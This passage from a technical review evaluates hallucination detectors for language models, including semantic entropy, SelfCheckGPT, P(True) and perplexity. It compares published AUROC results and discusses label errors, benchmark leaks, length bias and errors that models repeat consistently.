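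### When length does the work

On the document task, uncertainty was a weak signal of hallucination. With Llama 2 13B, the best predictor was the number of tokens in the answer, which had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best detector, which uses attention weights. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported statement. Of the shortest fifth of answers, 27% contained one, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count predicted hallucinations about as well as guessing.

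Sequence probability did much better on Mistral, where it and CCP each scored 0.76 on the document task and between 0.64 and 0.75 at every answer length. On the two Llama models, both fell to about 0.5 or below when compared on answers of similar length. The average of 0.64 for sequence probability therefore combines one model on which it works with two on which it mostly reflects answer length.

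Length probably also explains why, with Llama 2 13B, sequence probability scored 0.76 on questions about invented things while perplexity scored only 0.25. Answer length alone scored 0.87. Refusals tend to be short and invented descriptions long, and sequence probability falls with every added token, so it flags the long answers. Perplexity removes the effect of length, and without it, refusals usually look more suspect than invented descriptions. CCP also multiplies over all the words in an answer, so some of its 0.73 on this task may come from length.

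### Does self-evaluation work or not?

P(True) was no better than guessing on short facts in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, while self-evaluation had the highest average among the untrained detectors in *OpenHalDet*. Agnimo and colleagues read the probability of "True" immediately after the question, whereas the newer models in *OpenHalDet* could write before giving a verdict. The older models that Agnimo and colleagues tested also got 86% to 93% of the short questions wrong, so they may have lacked the knowledge to judge their answers.

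In Cherif's tests on even smaller models, self-evaluation ranked first of six methods with an AUROC of 0.688, ahead of agreement between samples, so small size alone doesn't seem to explain poor self-evaluation. Newer models' training and the room to reason before the verdict are both plausible explanations, but none of these tests separates their effects.

### Methods that need only text

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang compared only black-box methods. They reviewed 35 and tested 24 of them on four models and four dataset settings, including both open-ended questions and questions with fixed options. They measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones and how well calibrated it is.

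The methods fall into five groups according to where their signal comes from. Verbalization methods use the confidence a model expresses in numbers or hedging words. Sampling methods compare repeated answers, sometimes after changing the wording of the question. Explanation methods examine the model's reasoning, multi-agent methods have several agents interact, and hybrid methods combine signals.

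No method was best in every setting. On open questions, methods generally did well if they made the model compare several candidate answers, pooled its stated confidence over several samples, or combined different signals. When the answer options were fixed, methods that used the list of options directly had a clearer advantage.

Verbalized probability distribution is one method that compares candidate answers. The model must list several answers with probabilities that add up to one, including "None of the above" on open questions. For the bridge, it might give 0.60 for 1931, 0.25 for 1928, 0.05 for 1934 and 0.10 for none of these. Giving 1931 a probability of 0.90 would leave only 0.10 for everything else, so the model has to weigh the alternatives.

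This finding qualifies the poor results for verbalized confidence in *OpenHalDet*, where the model gave one number for one finished answer. A text-only detector can use more than that, but the advantage may not hold on every dataset. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for four guesses on TruthfulQA, its calibration improved, but its confidence scores became less useful for identifying wrong answers.

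Linguistic markers are largely missing from this evidence. Neither Li and colleagues nor Agnimo and colleagues tested them. Wang and Zhang review learned phrase values, but list them as suitable only for questions with fixed options.

### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

Semantic entropy had the lowest average in the *OpenHalDet* table, 0.60, although Farquhar and colleagues had measured 0.790 in 2024. The wider range of tasks in *OpenHalDet* explains some of the drop, since semantic entropy averaged 0.73 over the four newer models on TriviaQA, which both studies used. But it averaged only 0.59 on SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems that both studies also used.

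The samples did contain useful information, since the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT used the same five and averaged 0.86 on TriviaQA. It may have done better than semantic entropy partly because it scores the particular answer the user received, while semantic entropy scores only the question.

The two studies also computed semantic entropy differently:

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
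|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 10 | 5 |
| Entailment model | GPT-3.5 | RoBERTa-large |
| Weight of each sample | Length-normalized probability | Sequence probability, with no length correction mentioned |
| Models tested | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 |

These differences are documented, but nobody has changed them one at a time to measure their effects. The weighting could distort results most on mathematics, where Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step. Suppose a model writes five solutions of 100 tokens each, all with different results, and their log-probabilities are −40, −45, −50, −55 and −60. Without a correction for length, the first solution gets more than 99% of the weight, and the semantic entropy is 0.04 nats, which indicates near certainty even though no two samples agree. With length-normalized probabilities, the five weights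 are nearly equal and the entropy is close to the maximum of 1.61 nats.

The results of Agnimo and colleagues fit this explanation. They also weighted samples by uncorrected sequence probabilities, and semantic entropy scored 0.68 on short facts. Counting the groups of answers, without using probabilities, scored 0.73.

Long answers are also a problem because two worked solutions with the same result may not imply each other sentence by sentence, so the entailment model could put them in separate groups. Multiple-choice answers can be too short, since a bare "B" gives an entailment model little to compare. Li and colleagues replaced such letters with the text of the option for SelfCheckGPT, but do not mention doing so for semantic entropy.

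Newer models may also vary their answers less. On question answering, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.64 on the two Llama models and 0.59 on the two Qwen models, and other sampling methods also scored lower on Qwen. The lower scores would match the finding in *Semantic Energy* that Qwen3 8B often repeats a wrong answer in every sample.

The conjecture about weights would be easy to test because Li and colleagues stored their samples. Someone could use them to compute the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts every sample equally. Until then, the 0.60 result is better evidence of how this implementation performs on mixed tasks than of how semantic entropy performs on short factual questions.

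### Which tasks favour which signal

The best signal in *OpenHalDet* depended on the task. The table gives the detectors with the highest AUROC averaged over the four main models, excluding detectors that use activations. Differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Best with text only | Best with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | SelfCheckGPT, entailment (0.86) | Self-evaluation and perplexity (0.82) |
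| Common misconceptions | SelfCheckGPT, entailment (0.67) | Perplexity (0.62) |
| Mathematics | Lexical similarity (0.74) | Self-evaluation (0.79) |
| Programming | Lexical similarity (0.64) | Self-evaluation (0.68) |
| Tool use | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore (0.72) | Perplexity (0.77) |
| Answers from supplied documents | SelfCheckGPT, entailment (0.67) | Perplexity (0.69) |
| Summarization | SelfCheckGPT, entailment (0.63) | Self-evaluation (0.61) |

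Comparing samples works best on trivia, where a question usually has one short answer and a guess tends to change from sample to sample.

Self-evaluation did best on mathematics and programming, where the model has steps or code to check. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, averaging 0.59. This may be because the model checks its answer against the same false belief that produced it. The trained classifier reached 0.78 on that set, so the activations contained information about correctness that the model's verdict did not reflect.

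Perplexity probably leads on tool use because commands have to follow fixed rules, which leave little freedom in wording. A low token probability is therefore more likely to reflect doubt about which tool or value to choose than about how to word the command.

The two large comparisons disagree about how well perplexity detects answers that are unfaithful to a document. Both used tasks from RAGTruth, but perplexity scored 0.69 for Li and colleagues and 0.44 for Agnimo and colleagues. Li and colleagues had newer models write new answers and used automatic labels, while Agnimo and colleagues scored the original answers, which people had labelled. Using the test data to choose whether high or low perplexity signals a hallucination can't explain the whole gap, since it would raise 0.44 only to 0.56. Perplexity therefore remains unproven for checking faithfulness to a document.

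For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues got the best results from methods that measure contradiction between samples, including eccentricity, which scored 0.64. Two long texts about the same person rarely entail each other because each contains details that the other leaves out, but these omissions don't make the texts contradictory. On short answers, however, Lin and colleagues found that checking for entailment worked better than checking for contradiction.

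### From small models to large ones

Most of these numbers come from open models of modest size. *OpenHalDet* mainly tests models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Agnimo and colleagues test models with 7 to 13 billion, and Cherif tests models with at most 3 billion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may behave differently.

They also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, which gives some idea of what changes with model size. The table gives average AUROCs on those seven datasets.

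| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model, verbalized confidence beat lexical similarity, semantic entropy and both versions of SelfCheckGPT, although it had been among the weakest detectors on the smaller models. Self-evaluation (0.74) and perplexity (0.72) still did slightly better. The three models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause of this change.

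The improvement in verbalized confidence is consistent with the tests by Tao and colleagues, where the confidence scores stated by three large closed models had AUROCs of about 0.75 or more. The low averages for verbalized confidence in *OpenHalDet* are therefore a poor guide to how well the method can work on a large closed model.

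## Do the published rankings hold for other models, tasks and labels?

The large comparisons of 2026 found no detector best everywhere, and even their narrower rankings rely on the correctness labels being right. Most labels come from a text-matching rule or another model, and both make mistakes. If those mistakes depend on something a detector also measures, such as the length of an answer, they can rank a worse detector above a better one.

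### How one wrong label reverses a ranking

Many tests use Rouge-L to label answers as right or wrong. When the reference answer is one word, an answer of L words that contains it scores 2/(L + 1). If the reference is "1928" and the cut-off is 0.3, which is common, "The bridge opened in 1928" counts as right with a score of 0.33, but "The bridge opened to traffic in 1928" counts as wrong with 0.25, although it gives the same year.

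The table applies this rule to six invented answers. Each answers a different question and has a one-word reference.

| Answer | In fact | Words | Rouge-L | Label | Share of samples that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 3 | 0.50 | Right | 0.1 |
| B | Right | 5 | 0.33 | Right | 0.3 |
| C | Right | 14 | 0.13 | Wrong | 0.0 |
| D | Wrong | 4 | 0 | Wrong | 0.8 |
| E | Wrong | 10 | 0 | Wrong | 0.6 |
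| F | Wrong | 12 | 0 | Wrong | 0.2 |

When scored against the facts, disagreement between samples ranks eight of nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89, and word count ranks five correctly, an AUROC of 0.56. When scored against the labels, disagreement ranks five of eight pairs correctly (0.63) and word count ranks seven correctly (0.88). The labels differ from the facts only on answer C, a long, correct answer that is labelled wrong.

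Random label errors do less damage. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without changing the expected order. Their result simplifies to:

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of "right" labels that are correct, and b is the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% of the labels flip at random. Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would then score 0.74 and 0.66. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that gives the same figures.

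The loss is larger when hallucinations are rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, flipping the same 10% of labels leaves 180 answers labeled "wrong", half of which are actually correct. The two detectors would score about 0.65 and 0.60, and a small test could easily miss the difference.

### Length bias in published tests

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) scored six detectors against two sets of labels, one from Rouge-L and one from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference by meaning. The table shows five of the detectors on Google search questions that Mistral 7B answered. The first two in the table use the model's activations.

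| Detector | AUROC with Rouge-L labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity's score fell by 0.27, or 31% of its original value. (The paper's headline figure is 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score.) The distortion varied by model. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's score barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700.

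Three people also judged 200 of the Mistral answers. They agreed with 40% of Rouge-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

In another test, repeating the text of Mistral's answers four times, without adding any facts, raised the AUROC under Rouge-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

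Answer length can also be a real sign of error. With GPT-4o-mini's labels and five worked examples in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answers had an average AUROC of 0.693 across three question sets, higher than perplexity (0.635) and close to semantic entropy (0.732). On Llama, length scored only 0.671, while perplexity scored 0.784.

Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. Their length baselines did well with labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last with labels from a judge model. They had asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers may have varied too little in length for it to be informative. In both studies, the choice of label changed how well length appeared to work.

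Researchers can also use that choice to make a method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each detector reached the top three on question-answering tests, first with the average of several judges and then with whichever labelling rule suited the detector best. Perplexity reached the top three in 12.5% of tests with the averaged judges and 44% with its best rule. The lowest token probability rose from 12.5% to 50% and answer length from 31% to 56%, while TokenSAR did not gain.

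### When a model supplies the labels

Judge models agree with people better than word overlap does, but they can make the same errors as a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model as both judge and detector can inflate the detector's score. They also suggest that a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence might both depend on vocabulary or writing style.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Its benchmark consists of questions about supplied documents, with answers labelled both by people and by a judge model, whose labels were 74.9% accurate. One of the detectors tested used the judge's prompt with three examples added. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.692 with the human labels and 0.929 with the judge's labels. SelfCheckGPT's score rose only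 from 0.675 to 0.763, so the gap between the two detectors grew from 0.017 to 0.166.

Benchmarks with model-written hallucinations also need checking. GPT-3.5 wrote answers for *HaluEval* that were meant to be hallucinations, but some of them are not. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the judge JEV with GPT-6 on 240 HaluEval answers. On the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. After people corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 scored 98.3% and JEV scored 95.8%. Most of the corrected labels were ones that both judges had contradicted, so the recheck would have found few cases where the judges and the label were both wrong. The corrected scores may therefore be too high, but the reversal shows that a 0.8-point lead is weak evidence that one judge is better.

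More information can help a judge. Where the dataset supplied known wrong answers, Li and colleagues gave these to their judge along with the accepted answers. This reduces guesswork about near misses but does not replace human checking.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

In some benchmarks, the text that the model reads reveals the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six popular benchmarks put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A classifier that reads the model's activations can then pick up differences in wording instead of signs that the model is unsure.

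To measure the leak, they built a baseline that compares only the words in the two answers, without using the model. The table gives AUROCs with Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, their own trained classifier, uses changes in activations between layers.

| Score | *HaluEval*, answers in prompt | TruthfulQA, answers in prompt | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
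| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average logprob | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on freely written *HaluEval* answers, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. P(True), SelfCheckGPT and logprobs gained little from the leak. But their low scores on the first two collections are weak evidence of how they perform in normal use, because the benchmark, not the model, supplied the answers.

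Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors are close to chance once the leak is gone. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence against *HaluEval*. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. They also treat HaluBench as free of the leak, although wording alone was enough to score 0.77 there.

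Artificial errors can be easy to spot even without a leak. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT beat a plain judge model on *HaluEval*, with an F1 of 0.870 against 0.825. On RAGTruth, where the hallucinations arose naturally, the judge scored higher, at 0.617 against 0.342. SelfCheckGPT caught 94% of the RAGTruth hallucinations, but only 21% of its flags were correct. Its F1 fell partly because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, and they make up half of the *HaluEval* answers but a smaller share of RAGTruth. That difference cannot explain why the ranking reversed, since both detectors scored the same answers.

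The ranking also changed with the length of the supplied document. On documents under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT had an F1 of 0.739 and the judge 0.712. On those over 5,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT fell to 0.508 and the judge to 0.621.

### A ranking that reversed between two small models

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested detectors on two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, compressed by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions from memory, and the sampling detectors used five samples. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

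| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Length-normalized token score | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings was −0.80, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Mittal and Mittal conclude that published rankings do not transfer to models of this kind.

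The evidence for a true reversal is weak. Four detectors can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce a correlation this low in a sixth of such comparisons. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, and Qwen only 5. AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, so each of Qwen's five correct answers is in a fifth of the pairs. Moving one of them from the best position to the worst would change the AUROC by 0.20, while the four detectors' AUROCs on Qwen are only 0.036 apart. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge the small numbers and describe their result as a counterexample, not a general rule.

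The paper also calls the word-overlap baseline statistically indistinguishable from the other sampling methods because their intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't show that two detectors perform equally well. All four detectors scored the same answers, so a better test would resample the questions and compute the difference in performance between two detectors each time. The baseline also saves less computation than the paper suggests, because it avoids the entailment model but still needs the five samples.

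An accuracy of 2.5% is low enough to raise doubts about the labels too. The labelling rule used exact matching, with word overlap as a fallback, so it may have rejected correct answers in longer sentences. Mittal and Mittal do not report checking the labels by hand, though they plan to relabel the answers with a judge model.

Mittal and Mittal trust their labels less on TruthfulQA, where a rule compared each answer's words with lists of true and false options. All four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on both models. Under the rule, about 60% of answers counted as right, while published multiple-choice accuracy for such models is below 30%. Mittal and Mittal therefore attribute the low scores to the labels rather than the detectors. That is plausible, but semantic entropy also scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA in another study, because models repeat common misconceptions. Relabelling the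 same answers would show how much each cause contributes to the low scores.

### Whole answers, claims and spans

Rankings also fail to carry over when tests score different units of text. Suppose a model writes ten claims about the bridge and only the opening year is wrong. If the test labels whole answers, a detector that flags the whole answer is right. If the test labels claims, flagging everything gives a precision of one in ten. If it labels spans (stretches of text), the detector has to find the four characters "1931".

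Belikova and Rykov explain that scores for claims also depend on how a program splits the text. One program might count "a steel bridge that opened in 1931" as a single false claim, while another counts it as one true claim and one false one. This changes the share of false claims in the same text. CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 on claims in one study and 0.57 on short units of text in another. Because the two studies split text differently, these scores don't show that CCP works better on claims.

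In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same span prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In 22% of the pairs of differing annotations that Belikova and Rykov examined, one person's marks lay inside the other's.

Belikova and Rykov propose a score that tolerates this disagreement by giving full credit for a prediction inside a marked span. But predicting a single character in each span, which covers only 3.1% of the marked text on average, earns a perfect 1.000. On a measure of shared characters, the same prediction scores 0.031. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting both kinds of score.

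A program can combine scores for claims or spans into a score for the whole answer, but it cannot identify which words are false from that score alone.

### Other languages

Detectors may lose less accuracy than models do in languages with little training text. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in five languages. The table shows averages for questions about capitals. The detector is a small classifier that reads the model's attention outputs.

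| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, trained on the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, trained on English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| AUROC, trained on all five | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A detector that works in English can be almost useless in Urdu until it is trained on Urdu examples. Detectors were also less resilient on harder questions. On humanities exams in Bengali, a related classifier's score fell from 0.79 to 0.62, while the models' accuracy fell from 66% to 42%.

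Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which need no training, did worse than the classifiers in every language. Datta and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the change in the model's accuracy by the change in the detector's AUROC. By that measure, a detector that guessed at random in every language would look perfectly robust, so a small drop in AUROC is reassuring only if the detector scored well in English.

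Labels were less reliable outside English as well. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference text. When they checked by hand, this rule was correct in 95% of English cases and 88% of others. Most of the errors came from rejecting alternative spellings of names. Varied spelling could also lead a detector that counts words to score repeated answers as inconsistent, so the label and the detector could make the same mistake.

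### What a test must contain

To help someone choose a detector, a test needs answers from the model they will use, with the same prompts, settings, languages and kinds of request. Its labels should apply to the unit of text that matters to the user, such as whole answers for withholding bad ones or spans for highlighting errors.

People should check a sample of the labels, including long answers and answers in each language, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show which kinds of answers were mislabeled. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini's labels matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers, but it marked 83 right answers as wrong and only 4 wrong answers as right. If those 83 answers were mostly long or oddly worded, the errors could favor some detectors.

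Using several judges makes the results steadier. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute a separate AUROC with each judge's labels and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. In programming and mathematics, a program can often check answers exactly, which avoids judge errors.

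The test should score answer length as a detector, because a method that does no better than a word count isn't worth the extra effort. It should also compare the other detectors on answers of similar length.

Every score should be reported with an error bar. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06 when measured on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and about ±0.03 with 400 of each. The width depends mostly on the smaller group, so if a test has only five right answers, adding more wrong ones barely narrows the interval.

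A detector's cut-off must be chosen on different answers from those used to test it. If someone tries many cut-offs on 200 answers and reports the best result, that result is partly due to chance. Counting missed hallucinations and false alarms on a second set gives a fairer estimate of how the detector will perform, provided hallucinations are about as common in that set as in real use.

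## Which errors do all four signals miss, and does combining them help?

Even a well-tested detector will miss some errors, because a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact. If the model has firmly learned the wrong year, 1931, all five further answers will give it, and the other signals will change too.

| | Original example | Firm false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Five further answers | 1931, 1931, 1931, 1928, 1934 | 1931, 1931, 1931, 1931, 1931 |
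| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.95 nats | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability of "1931" | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty from CCP | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 99% |
| Hedging words | None | None |

The answer is still wrong, but every signal now indicates that it is safe. If the model has learned just as firmly the true fact that a nearby tunnel opened in 1934, the tunnel answer will get the same scores, so no cut-off can separate the two answers.

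Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. If a model gives 1931 with a probability of 0.95, all five samples will say 1931 about 77% of the time, and all fifteen about 46% of the time. More samples are therefore more likely to include another year, but this is equally true when the model gives a correct answer with the same probability.

### How often models repeat an error

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models each question three times. It counted a hallucination when none of the three answers contained the accepted one, and a repeated error when at least two of the three wrong answers agreed. For example, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although he plays football. The table gives the share of hallucinations that were repeated errors.

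| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 63% | 65% |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 29% | 16% |

Llama hallucinated on 29% of the TriviaQA questions, so it repeated an error on about 19% of all the questions. Dream repeated far fewer of its errors. Dream and LLaDA are both diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill in the words over many steps, so this method of generating text doesn't explain the difference.

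These shares are high partly because requiring only two of three answers to match is a lenient test. Suppose a model gives the wrong year 1931 60% of the time and different wrong years the rest of the time. It will give 1931 at least twice in three samples about 65% of the time, but it will give 1931 in all 15 of 15 samples less than once in a thousand trials. Tan and colleagues count an error as consistent only when 15 samples match, so their consistent errors are a much smaller group.

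Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues in today's much larger models, consistent errors will make up a growing share of their errors.

### What the detectors pick up

Tan and colleagues measured how much harder consistent errors are to detect by building a separate test set for each of the two groups, with equal numbers of errors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ. The classifier reads the model's activations and was trained on answers from the question set it wasn't tested on.

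| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average logprob | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained classifier | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained detectors on inconsistent errors and the worst on consistent ones. Its AUROC on consistent errors is below 0.5 because these errors nearly always have an entropy of zero, while some correct answers vary across samples and score higher. If all consistent errors and 80% of correct answers had an entropy of zero, the AUROC would be 0.40.

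P(True) detects consistent errors better than the bridge example suggests. Its AUROC on these errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 on TriviaQA, so models often gave a lower probability to "True" for an error they repeated every time. On SciQ, the range was only 0.53 to 0.66. An error that every signal misses is therefore an extreme case, since P(True) gives some indication of many consistent errors. Tan and colleagues did not test hedging words.

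Darshan and colleagues found a similar gap for disagreement between samples, which had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. They point out that this result is partly circular, because they also used agreement between the samples to classify errors as repeated. They therefore kept the same groups but instead measured how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

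An overall AUROC hides this difference because it is a weighted average of the two scores:

Overall AUROC = c × AUROC on consistent errors + (1 − c) × AUROC on inconsistent errors

Here c is the share of errors that are consistent. With the averages for semantic entropy, the overall AUROC would be 0.80 if 20% of the errors were consistent and 0.63 if 60% were. The same detector can therefore look much worse on a new model only because a smaller share of that model's errors are easy to catch.

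### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five samples, then asked them again after one of two introductions. One imitates a child who wants help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students taking a test where a guess is better than no answer.

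The researchers measured the model's certainty in answers that had become wrong, using semantic entropy, the probability of the first word, and the difference in probability between the two most likely first words. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. These cut-offs still classed between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations as confident.

Training Mistral to follow instructions made it more certain of its hallucinations. About 20% of the base model's hallucinations had a first-word probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its hallucinations as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

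These errors differ from the false belief about the bridge because the model can produce the right answer. For example, it might say 1928 when asked plainly but 1931 whenever a child seems to be asking. Repeating the child's request five times would give five matching wrong answers, but asking the plain question would reveal the conflict. Rewording the prompt for some of the samples may therefore catch errors that ordinary sampling misses.

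Rewording the prompt won't catch all of these confident errors. With Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error after at least one of the two introductions did so after both, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The 10% to 40% range applies only to questions the model could answer, asked in ways meant to cause mistakes, so it isn't an estimate of how often users will meet such errors.

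### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others that fit it. If a model wrongly writes that a bridge opened in 1931, it might then say that the mayor in 1931 opened it. The model may give the mayor's name a high probability because it fits the wrong date.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model searched the web to check each claim. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%. The larger model made fewer errors, but its error rate rose much more after an error.

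Chakrabarti then tested semantic entropy on the unsupported claims, using 25 other answers to the same prompt. An entailment model classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score was the entropy over these three classes.

| Model | First unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that follow directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
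| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

Nearly four times as many claims followed an error as were first errors (10,900 against 2,858), so the detector gave its weakest warnings where most of the errors were. Token probabilities showed a similar pattern. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose at the start of the first false claim, but half of that rise disappeared within one token. A larger model's disagreement with the model took several tokens to fade by half.

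Chakrabarti concludes that detectors relying on the model's own probabilities cannot catch these later errors. The semantic entropy results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the entropy is zero when all 25 answers are neutral toward a claim, just as it is when all 25 support it. Answers that give a different opening year need not mention an invented mayor, and if none of the 25 does, they all count as neutral. The scoring rule may therefore cause part of the drop.

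SelfCheckGPT with prompting might handle these claims better, because 25 answers that don't mention the mayor would produce a score near 1. Chakrabarti doesn't report results for this method, or the semantic entropy scores for supported claims that are needed to calculate an AUROC.

### Averaging and multiplying scores

Combining detectors helps when they miss different errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 40 of 100 hallucinations. Both will miss about 16 of the same hallucinations if their misses are independent, but could miss all the same 40 if the misses are caused by the same falsehoods the model learned.

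BSDetector, which Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller proposed in 2023, combines consistency with self-reflection. As Bouchard and Chauhan describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Compare the main answer with several samples, and average a score for exact matches with a score for the absence of contradiction.
2. Ask the model whether its answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.
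3. Take a weighted average of the two results.

In the original bridge example, three of the five samples match the main answer and two contradict it, so the consistency is 0.6. If the model rates its answer "correct" and consistency has a weight of 0.7, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.72. A rating of "uncertain" would lower the confidence to 0.57. If all five samples give 1931 and the model rates the answer "correct", the confidence is 1 whatever the weights are.

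CoCoA multiplies its scores instead of averaging them, so its CocoaMSP version is zero whenever the samples all agree, even if the token probabilities are low. An average would still partly reflect those low probabilities. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, CocoaMSP did better than sequence probability alone on short facts and long answers, but worse on the other two tasks.

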